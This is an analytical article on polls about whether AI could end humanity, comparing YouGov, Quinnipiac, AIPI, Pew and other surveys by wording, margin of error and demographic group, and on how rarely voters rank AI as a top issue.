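Quinnipiac's total is 28 points above YouGov's from the spring, partly because "could potentially threaten" is a weaker phrase than "will cause the end". The news in September is another reason. A further reason is that 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer, perhaps because people feel some pressure to choose on the telephone. Counting only people with an opinion would raise YouGov's total to 54%, which would remove about a third of the difference.

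Naming a specific cause of extinction also affects the answers. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any particular danger, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. This is illogical, since extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more plausible than the broader category that contains it. It may also explain why YouGov found only 41% concerned in early 2026 that "a technology" would end the human race. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so that figure should have been higher than the one for AI alone.

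The highest figure in the table comes from *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation in the United States. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. People who doubted the risk but supported congressional oversight could not answer the two parts separately. Some people also agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. Before this question, respondents had answered half a dozen others about safety reviews, two of which mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

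Other answers in the AIPI survey show how much the choice of alternatives matters. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the alternative was safety rules for AI companies. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both quote the survey accurately. Support for the ban was ten points higher among women than men in the first case, and equal in the second.

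In April 2023 YouGov tested wording more formally, though on a pause in AI development instead of extinction. It randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question. Support for a pause was 57% with a plain question, 61% with one that mentioned the technology leaders' open letter, and 60% with one that added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But about 333 people saw each version, so a difference of less than seven points would have been hard to detect. The three versions were also much more alike than "likely" and "could potentially threaten".

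On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The question had no middle option and didn't mention worry. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% might choose either answer, depending on what they mean by realistic. YouGov's British and American questions therefore can't show which country is more afraid. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* does suggest that worry was rising in Britain too that month, after a week of warnings about AI.

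### How large a gap has to be

Wording matters less for comparing groups within one poll, because men and women answer the same question. Chance matters more. For a simple random sample, the margin of error for one group, at the usual 95% level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who give an answer and n is the size of the group. It is largest when p is one half. A subgroup of 150 then has a margin of 8 points. For a gap between two groups, the uncertainty in both counts:

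margin for a gap = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With 700 men and 700 women this comes to about 5 points, so a smaller difference may be chance.

Weighting makes real polls less precise than these formulas suggest. If each young Hispanic man in a sample counts three times, one man's unusual opinions also count three times. The *design effect* measures this loss of precision as the variance of a result in the actual survey divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of the design effect gives the corrected margin.

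The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.68 for a survey about AI of 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel. The sample was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people, and its margin of error was 3.5 percentage points instead of 2.7. The next table applies the same design effect to several comparisons, assuming that about half of each group is worried.

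| Comparison | Simple random sample | Design effect of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| One subgroup of 150 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 700 men and 700 women | ±5 | ±7 |
| 533 men and 565 women | ±6 | ±8 |
| 722 white and 141 Black respondents | ±9 | ±12 |

YouGov publishes enough detail to check its design effect. When unequal weights are the only problem, the design effect is roughly one plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. In the spring 2026 survey, the mean was 1 and the standard deviation 0.809, which gives a design effect of 1.65. This raises the margin of error for 1,099 people from 3.0 points, the margin for a simple random sample, to the 3.8 that YouGov reports. Politico's margin of 2.2 points is that of a simple random sample of 2,064 people. With a design effect like YouGov's, it would be about 2.8.

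These margins cover only chance, so for opt-in polls, whose volunteers may be unusual, they are best read as a minimum.

### Gender, race, income and education

The next table compares groups in the two surveys with the fullest crosstabs. YouGov surveyed adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and published the survey itself. AIPI, an advocacy group, sponsored a survey of likely voters conducted through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Group sizes before weighting are in brackets.

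| | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov: not very or not at all concerned | AIPI: agree there is "a serious risk of losing control" and Congress should ensure it is addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 45% (1,098) | 38% | 84% (1,006) |
| Men | 45% (533) | 40% | 84% (473) |
| Women | 46% (565) | 35% | 83% (533) |
| White | 43% (722) | 41% | 85% (701) |
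| Black | 45% (141) | 32% | 79% (185) |
| Hispanic | 47% (156) | 28% | 85% (55) |
| Family income under $50,000 | 49% (410) | 32% | – |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 44% (305) | 42% | – |
| $100,000 or more | 43% (254) | 46% | – |
| No college degree | 46% (711) | 32% | 82% (686) |
| College degree | 43% (387) | 48% | 86% (320) |
| Aged 18–29 (AIPI: 18–34) | 43% (282) | 35% | 77% (215) |
| Aged 30–44 (AIPI: 35–49) | 43% (295) | 38% | 85% (281) |
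| Aged 45–64 (AIPI: 50–64) | 48% (312) | 36% | 80% (204) |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% (209) | 41% | 89% (306) |
| Democrats | 52% (362) | 36% | 87% (361) |
| Independents | 38% (427) | 40% | 82% (305) |
| Republicans | 48% (309) | 35% | 82% (339) |
| Harris voters | 52% (424) | 36% | 89% (394) |
| Trump voters | 47% (364) | 36% | 80% (368) |

The gender gap is one point in each survey, but in opposite directions. In YouGov's, women were slightly more likely to be very concerned (20% against 16%) and men slightly more likely to be unconcerned, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The true gap could be anywhere from about nine points more concern among women to about seven points more among men. That range is consistent with a modest white male effect or its opposite, but not with men being the main worriers.

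AIPI's one-point gap is less informative because groups have little room to differ when five in six people agree with a statement. In the same poll, women were nearly twice as likely as men to call themselves "mostly concerned" about AI in general.

The totals by race are again too close to distinguish, but 14% of white respondents were *very* concerned, compared with 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents. A gap needs to be about ten points to count here, and both gaps are just large enough. White respondents chose "somewhat concerned" more often, which offset most of the difference. The AIPI survey found the opposite pattern, with Black voters six points less likely than white voters to see a serious risk, but that gap is within the margin of about nine points.

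Income and education give the clearest results, and they go against the population claim, because richer and better educated people were more likely to be unconcerned about AI ending humanity. Some 46% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 were unconcerned, compared with 32% of those below $50,000. The figures were 48% for graduates and 32% for people without a degree. These gaps of 14 and 16 points are well beyond the eight to ten that chance could easily produce.

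Those gaps hardly show in the totals for concern, because less educated and poorer respondents answered "not sure" more often. That answer came from 22% of people without degrees and 10% of graduates. Among people who had an opinion, 59% of those without degrees were concerned, compared with 47% of graduates. The figures were 60% for the lowest income group and 48% for the highest, and 57% for women and 53% for men. Excluding people who aren't sure is a little risky, since they might lean one way if pressed, but the gaps that remain probably reflect real differences in how many people reject the idea.

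A table this size will contain some gaps by luck, because about one comparison in twenty passes the usual significance test when there is no real difference. The gap by race only just passes and needs repeating. The gap by education is about twice as large as it needs to be to pass, so luck is a much less plausible explanation.

The pattern partly fits the vulnerability account. People with less money seem to take the danger more seriously, and so do Black and Hispanic people, though this is less certain. But the gap between white men and white women was one of the most reliable findings in the surveys of the 1990s, and here the overall gender gap nearly disappears. Neither table separates white men from white women, so a smaller gap between them could still exist.

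### Age and experience with AI

Age gaps have not been stable. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov's much larger first poll had also found that older people worried less. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%, so even allowing for chance, the gap was no longer close to 30 points. In the AIPI survey, the oldest voters were 12 points more likely than the youngest to see a serious risk of losing control.

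The 2023 age gap partly reflected worry about extinction in general. Young adults were more than twice as likely as the oldest to worry about the human race ending for any reason, and they worried more about climate change and asteroids. It is unclear why the difference would disappear for AI. Perhaps older people had heard little about AI in 2023 and have heard more since.

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If ignorance caused the fear, people who never used AI should have been more worried. Frequent users may have been younger, but age probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons. Working in technology seems to make little difference. In the survey of early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human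 race, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 41% of Americans overall.

### The rise among liberals

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction from AI in 2023, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, compared with 44% of conservatives. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, chance could easily produce a change of about 11 points, but not the 19-point rise among liberals.

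Other polls also found more worry among Democrats than Republicans, though by smaller margins. In the survey on "a technology", Democrats were nine points more concerned than Republicans. Harris voters were nine points more likely than Trump voters to agree with AIPI's statement about losing control. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On a broader question, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

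The timing of the change is harder to establish. In YouGov's spring survey, Democrats were only four points more concerned than Republicans, less than half the gap needed to rule out chance, and the national total had not risen since 2023. Most of the rise among liberals might therefore have come after April. But if liberals are a quarter of the population, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the total, which an ordinary poll could miss. The party figures may also miss some of the rise, because Democrats and liberals are not the same group.

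One possible cause is that liberals and conservatives trust different people. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages that told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Donald Trump had also dismissed fears of extinction, which may have given his supporters a reason to discount them. Identity-protective cognition would predict a split like this once AI safety came to mean regulating companies. But it would also predict that conservatives became less worried, when in fact their level of worry stayed the same and only liberals' changed.

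Whatever the cause, the shift makes the population claim less plausible than it was in 2023. In the AIPI survey, 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans were women, and 62% of the Democrats and 83% of the Republicans were white. If liberals and conservatives differ in roughly the same way, the Americans who worry about AI ending humanity have become less male and less white.

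## Gender, income and race gaps in general attitudes to AI

Surveys about AI in general often have larger samples than the extinction polls, so they can detect smaller gaps between groups, and researchers designed some of them to find out why the gaps exist. But people can dislike AI for many reasons besides catastrophe, so these surveys offer only indirect evidence on the population claim. The gender and income results go against the claim, because women are more negative about AI than men, and the best-off Americans are less negative than everyone else. The race results partly support it, because white Americans are the most negative group.

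### Men and women in Pew's 2026 survey

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults from its randomly recruited panel. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. The figures for men and women come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026).

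| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use AI chatbots | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily | 27% | 20% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 55% | 41% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 36% | 43% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 22% | 11% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 27% | 33% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 29% | 17% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |

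With roughly 2,500 people of each sex, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, even allowing for unequal weights. Every gap in the table except the first is larger than that. The gaps in optimism are larger than the gaps in pessimism. Men were 11 points more likely than women to expect a benefit to society and 7 points less likely to expect harm.

Women's more negative attitudes to AI are often attributed to their knowing less about it, but this is probably not the main cause. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo et al., 2025) found that women knew less about AI, used it less and were more anxious about it than men, and linked the anxiety to stereotypes that discourage women from technical fields. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the gap in attitudes should have narrowed as more women started using AI. In 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of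 American women had used a chatbot. By 2026 the gap in use had shrunk from 11 points to 3, which is small enough to be chance, yet women were still clearly more negative about AI.

Having ever used a chatbot is a crude measure of familiarity with AI, and men still use chatbots more often and have heard more about AI. But people who had heard a lot about AI were almost as likely to expect harm to society (39%) as people who had heard a little (41%). If women had heard as much as men, about 14% of them would move from "a little" to "a lot". At national rates, that would lower the share of women expecting harm by about 0.3 points, compared with a gender gap of 7 points, and raise the share expecting a benefit by about one point, compared with a gap of 11. This calculation is rough because it applies national rates to women, but it leaves most of both gaps unexplained.

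Young adults are also evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity makes people negative about AI. Two-thirds of people under 30 use chatbots, the highest share of any age group, but they are also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society. In Pew's surveys of teenagers and AI experts, female respondents were also more negative than male respondents.

### Risk aversion and exposed jobs

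Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro, political scientists at the University of British Columbia and Northeastern University, worked with three colleagues to test two other explanations for the gender gap. One was that women dislike risk more than men do, and the other was that women have more to lose from AI at work. They presented the research at a conference as *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* and published the finished paper in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the sample was 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel. They answered in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works.

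Respondents first rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so neither sex agreed with the statement on average. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* says women are "about 11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits. That is a mistake, because women's average rating was 11% higher than men's, and averages don't show how many people hold a view.

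To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked whether people would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so preferring the certain money shows an aversion to risk. More women than men chose the certain money, among both graduates and non-graduates.

Exposure to AI at work was harder to measure, because nobody knows which jobs AI will eventually change. The researchers mainly measured it by education, reasoning that graduates can adapt more easily, and checked this against measures based on occupation. Women's jobs were more exposed than men's, largely because more women do clerical, administrative and service work.

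Men and women who chose the gamble rated AI about equally risky. A clear gap appeared only among people who chose the guaranteed money. Education made less difference to the gap. Graduates of both sexes saw less risk than non-graduates, but women saw more risk than men in both groups. Fortune (2026) reports that women also saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or automate them.

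Attitudes to risk therefore seem to matter more than exposure, but giving each a fixed share of the gap would be misleading. Men and women who disliked risk equally were not equally worried, so the gap doesn't exist only because more women dislike risk. Disliking risk also seems to be more strongly linked to worry about AI among women than among men. The next table shows how these two effects can combine. The average ratings for all men and all women are real, but the other figures are made up.

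| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the certain money | 60% | 75% |
| Average rating among those who take it | 4.63 | 5.16 |
| Average rating among those who gamble | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Average rating overall** | **4.38** | **4.87** |

If only 60% of these women took the certain money, as the men did, their overall average would fall to 4.70, closing about 36% of the gap. If instead 75% of the men took it, their average would rise to about 4.48, closing only 19%. Both calculations are legitimate, so in this example the greater number of risk-averse women accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the gap. Most of the rest comes from risk-averse women being more worried than equally risk-averse men. The lottery doesn't explain why they would be more worried.

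The researchers also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. People read about an employer considering generative AI, and the researchers randomly varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30%, support averaged 2.98 out of 5 among men and 2.63 among women. Women's support for government intervention also rose as the chance fell, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

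Magistro told Northeastern Global News that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite show that, because a 30% chance of job gains is both worse and less certain than a 100% chance. Women may have reacted more strongly because they cared more about the jobs or expected to lose their own. The lottery avoids this problem by giving both options the same average value. A version of the experiment with certain job losses would help to separate the explanations, because the gap should close again if women mainly dislike uncertainty, but stay open if they mainly care more about the losses.

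Respondents also described AI's risks and benefits in their own words. Women were 6 to 7 points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were. Job loss, loss of skills and inequality were among the main risks both sexes named. The Brighter Side of News reports that more women than men mentioned losing control of the technology, which would be the result most relevant to worry about AI catastrophe. But its sentence seems meant to contrast the sexes and gives both comparisons in the same direction, so it may have reversed one of them.

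The gender gap also appears outside North America. The University of Oxford describes an earlier study by much the same team that found a significant gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work across ten advanced economies. But it is unclear how far the explanation applies beyond work. Extinction is about as uncertain and severe as a risk can be, so if a general dislike of risk caused the gender gap, the gap should be at least as wide for extinction. In YouGov's extinction poll of spring 2026, the gap was only one point.

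### Worry and use in Britain

Research on British adults suggests that women and men may differ more in how they act on their worries about AI than in how much they worry. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed a government survey of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health, with 33% of men and 14% of women using it that often in 2024.

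The title of Stephany and Duszynski's paper implies that women worry more, but its figures give little support for this. The paper lists how many people named each risk in 2024 and what share of them were women, so readers can calculate how many men and women named each one.

| Risk from AI | Women who named it | Men who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 40% | 36% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% |
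| Bias | 12% | 15% |
| Mental health | 11% | 9% |
| Climate impact | 8% | 9% |

No gap was larger than four points, and men worried more than women about three of the five risks. Women were not noticeably more worried overall, but worried women were less likely than worried men to use AI regularly.

Stephany and Duszynski then combined four of the risks, leaving out bias, into a score for each person. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict weekly AI use from this score, education, occupation and understanding of AI. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the risk score was the second most useful predictor for women but only the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it was the most useful for both sexes. The models were not very accurate. Given one weekly user and one other person, they would identify the weekly user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with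 50% for guessing.

The most striking figure in the paper is a gender gap of nearly 46 points in personal use of AI among people who worry about mental health and also understand AI well. Much of this gap is probably due to chance. Stephany and Duszynski compared many such combinations, some with little more than 50 people. With 25 men and 25 women, the margin of error for a gap can be as large as 28 points, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true difference. When they paired worry about mental health with worry about jobs instead, the gap was only 6 points.

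Stephany and Duszynski also matched people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 one, to see whether greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with greater use. The share of young women using AI rose from 14% in 2023 to 34% among the more optimistic matches in 2024, while the share of young men rose from 22% to 38%. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, and they conclude that optimism matters more to women. But increases of 20 and 16 points are too similar to support that conclusion. As they acknowledge, the comparison also can't establish causation. Worry may put people off AI, but using AI may also make people less worried.

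The risk score includes no catastrophic risks. But if worry deters women from using AI more than it deters men, usage is a poor guide to who is worried. Many men could use AI enthusiastically and still think it is dangerous.

### Income and education

Pew divides Americans into three income groups, adjusting for the size of their households and the local cost of living.

| | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
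|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 41% | 49% | 66% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 40% | 42% | 33% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Not sure about the effect on society | 19% | 11% | 8% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 32% | 32% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 17% | 22% | 34% |

Upper-income Americans are less pessimistic about AI than middle- and lower-income Americans, who are about equally pessimistic. The difference is clearer after excluding people who weren't sure. Among the rest, 36% of the upper-income group expected AI to harm society, compared with 47% of the middle-income group and 49% of the lower-income group. The difference is larger still for AI's effect on people's own lives, where only the upper-income group has more optimists than pessimists.

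This fits the idea that people accept a technology's dangers more easily when they expect to gain from it, which Flynn and colleagues proposed for white men in 1994. It fits poorly with Gebru's suggestion that comfort leaves people free to dwell on AI, at least if that suggestion applies to comfortable people in general. However, Pew's upper-income group contains roughly a fifth of Americans, including many ordinary professionals, so its answers don't show what billionaires in particular think.

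Graduates in the North American study also saw less risk in AI than non-graduates did. But when the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans about 16 worries in October 2025, neither income, education nor social class predicted people's average level of worry, according to Travis M. in *Study Report*.

Sample size could account for the disagreement. A survey of 403 people would usually miss a gap of 7 points, like the one between Pew's lower and upper groups. The analysis also included income, education and class together. Because these tend to be correlated, each may have added little predictive power once the other two were in the model. Pew's much larger survey is therefore better evidence that the gap exists, though the gap is modest.

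### Race

The results for race go the other way. In Pew's survey, white Americans were the most likely to expect AI to harm society and Asian Americans by far the least likely.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 43% | 36% | 35% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 15% | 18% | 15% | 30% |
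| Not sure about the effect on society | 12% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 33% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 21% | 23% | 20% | 41% |

Part of the difference exists because Black and Hispanic respondents were more often unsure. Among people who gave a view, 49% of white respondents expected harm to society, compared with 43% of Hispanic, 43% of Black and 26% of Asian respondents. This reduces the gap between white respondents and Black and Hispanic respondents to about six points. If about 500 respondents were Black and 3,300 were white, a six-point gap between those two groups is roughly at the threshold of statistical significance. The gap between white and Asian Americans is much larger. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian Americans' greater optimism persisted after they accounted for gender, age, income and education,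 although the Asian sample included only English speakers.

Other differences between the groups do not easily explain why white Americans are more pessimistic. White, Black and Hispanic adults were about equally likely to use chatbots and to have heard a lot about AI. White Americans are on average older and richer than Black and Hispanic Americans, and in this survey older and richer people were less pessimistic. Comparing people of the same age and income would therefore probably widen the gap.

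This is the only result in Pew's tables that supports the population claim, and it is the opposite of what the white male effect predicts for race. But it doesn't show that white men are especially worried. Men as a whole were less pessimistic than women, and Pew's tables don't divide each race by gender, so white women may account for much of the white pessimism.

The pattern may not apply to catastrophe, since white Americans were less likely than Black or Hispanic Americans to say they were very concerned in YouGov's extinction poll a few weeks later. Concern about AI in general is also common across racial groups. More than half of Black adults, and about six in ten or more of white, Hispanic and Asian adults, told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

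### Sixteen separate worries

Asking the same people about many dangers can show whether the gaps in worry about catastrophe match those for more familiar harms. Clearer Thinking's survey comes closest to doing this. Its 403 participants rated 16 worries from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The worries included AI taking jobs, bias and discrimination, misinformation, authoritarian surveillance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

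Women were slightly more worried than men on average across the 16. Describing oneself as spiritual was the only other trait that notably predicted more worry. All the traits together, including age, politics and knowledge of AI, accounted for only 8% of the variation between people. Travis M. did not report results by race.

For the individual worries, he reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Being a woman correlated this strongly with only two of the 16 worries, autonomous weapons and inequality (0.17 each). Its correlations with worry about superintelligence, job loss, bias, misinformation and surveillance (the closest item to privacy) were not strong enough to be reported. Neither were the correlations of income and education with worry about superintelligence.

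The gender gaps for superintelligence, jobs and bias were all too small to report. This is only weak evidence that the gaps are equal, because with about 400 people, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. A correlation of 0.14 between gender and worry about superintelligence would have gone unreported, even though it is practically the same as the 0.17 for weapons. The results do make it unlikely that men worry *much* more than women about superintelligence, or rich people much more than poor people.

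The superintelligence item was also only partly about extinction. About half the participants read only a sentence about an AI that surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The others read a longer description, which ended with a warning that such an AI could mean "the end of all life on earth". Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 worries, though its average was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". The average across all 16 worries was only 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

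People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others too, so surveys of general attitudes are some guide to worry about catastrophe. The average correlation between any two of the worries was 0.48, which means that one worry typically predicts about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in another. Worry about jobs, for example, would therefore leave most of the variation in worry about superintelligence unexplained.

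Pew's question about society is broader still. When Pew asked people what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Many of the women and white Americans who expect AI to harm society may be thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or stolen data, and may never have considered whether AI could end humanity.

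## Whether people put extinction first when nobody prompts them

Many Americans say that AI could end humanity, but very few treat AI as one of the country's main problems. Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction from the poll's overall figures.

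| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not think it likely, or not sure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| **Total** | **6%** | **94%** | **100%** |

Because of rounding, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. Even so, about nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI. They seem to have been only slightly more likely to name AI (about 7%) than voters who didn't expect extinction (about 5%). Many of the people who named AI were probably thinking of jobs or data centers.

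Some of the 27% may put prices ahead of extinction because they had never thought about the idea before agreeing with it. Others may believe it but think it is far off, or see no difference between the parties on it. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until AI affects their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

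### AI among the country's problems

Other rankings give similar results. Echelon Insights, an American polling firm, shows likely voters 16 issues and asks which are the biggest and second biggest facing the country. In its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% put AI first and 4% put it first or second. A month later the figures were 2% and 4%, compared with 45% for the cost of living, according to Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* reports that AI came 29th on a list of 39 issues in spring 2026, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

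These lists mention AI, but Gallup doesn't when it asks Americans what the most important problem facing the country is. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,200 adults reached through randomly selected numbers that July, found that 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology, a category that had not passed 1% in any month since January. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted someone who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment.

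The environment, including climate change, also got 1% in July, though a year earlier a third of Americans had told YouGov that climate change was among the most likely causes of human extinction. Gallup's question evidently screens out slow or uncertain dangers of every kind, so AI's tiny share shows that people don't put it first, not that they think the danger is imaginary.

White men are about 30% of adults. Even if they were the only people who named technology in Gallup's July poll, fewer than 2% of them would have named it. If a third of white men count as wealthy, and only those men named it, the share of wealthy white men who did so would be at most 5%. Chance could raise these limits slightly, but Gallup's results were similar in seven consecutive months. So few white men, even wealthy ones, put AI catastrophe first.

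The priority claim could still be true of the few people who put extinction first. About 60 of the 3,008 voters in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, and the published summary doesn't give their race or gender. A sample of 60 is large enough to detect a majority that is 75% men but not one that is 60% men, because the margin of error on the share of men would be about 13 points, or 16 with a typical design effect. Pollsters would have to combine many surveys to describe this group properly.

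### Rankings since September 2026

All of those surveys took place before the burst of publicity in September 2026, when 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Prompted worry remained high in October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

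But the publicity did not make AI voters' top concern before the November midterm elections. In Pew's survey, the economy was the top issue for all voters, and clear majorities of both parties' voters also called the future of democracy very important (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). At the end of October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures of 85% for the economy, 84% for living costs and 64% for the war.

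The most direct comparison comes from an AP-NORC survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. AI may still have gained ground, since an issue can rise from 4% to 15% without coming near the top. Even if AI had ranked higher, that would not have meant that voters feared extinction. The same article mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community, and that objection alone could lead someone to rank AI high.

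### What people name as likely causes of extinction

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asked 1,452 British adults to list, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the results.

Rethink Priorities weighted its sample to match the British population and estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. An estimated 25% would name asteroids or other cosmic events. In similar surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

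More people choose AI when a survey lists it as an option. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 Americans that August, respondents could pick up to three causes from a list, and 16% picked robots or AI. The two American figures come from different years and samples, so the list may not explain the whole difference. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

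The British survey gives little support to the idea that AI comes to mind mainly for privileged people. Men named AI slightly more often than women, but this could easily be chance, and education made no clear difference. Ethnic minority respondents other than Asians tended to name AI more often than white respondents, though they named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often.

YouGov's American figures are mostly flat too.

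| | Picked AI as a likely cause of extinction | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 488 |
| Women | 17% | 640 |
| White | 16% | 721 |
| Black | 17% | 145 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 178 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 15% | 450 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 16% | 292 |
| $100,000 or more | 21% | 242 |
| Democrats | 12% | 406 |
| Republicans | 18% | 286 |

Income is the only trait in the table that points towards the priority claim. The six-point gap between the richest and poorest groups is smaller than the eight or so points needed to rule out chance, and it is partly due to poorer respondents more often saying they didn't know. It also conflicts with YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which richer people were more likely to be *unconcerned* about AI ending humanity.

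Another problem is that respondents could give only three answers, so those who named climate change had one fewer place for AI. In all, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which may be why Republicans picked AI more often. Rethink Priorities offers the same explanation for its surprising finding that voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, were the most likely to name AI. Groups that worry a lot about climate change may be more worried about AI than these figures show.

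### Which warnings move people to act

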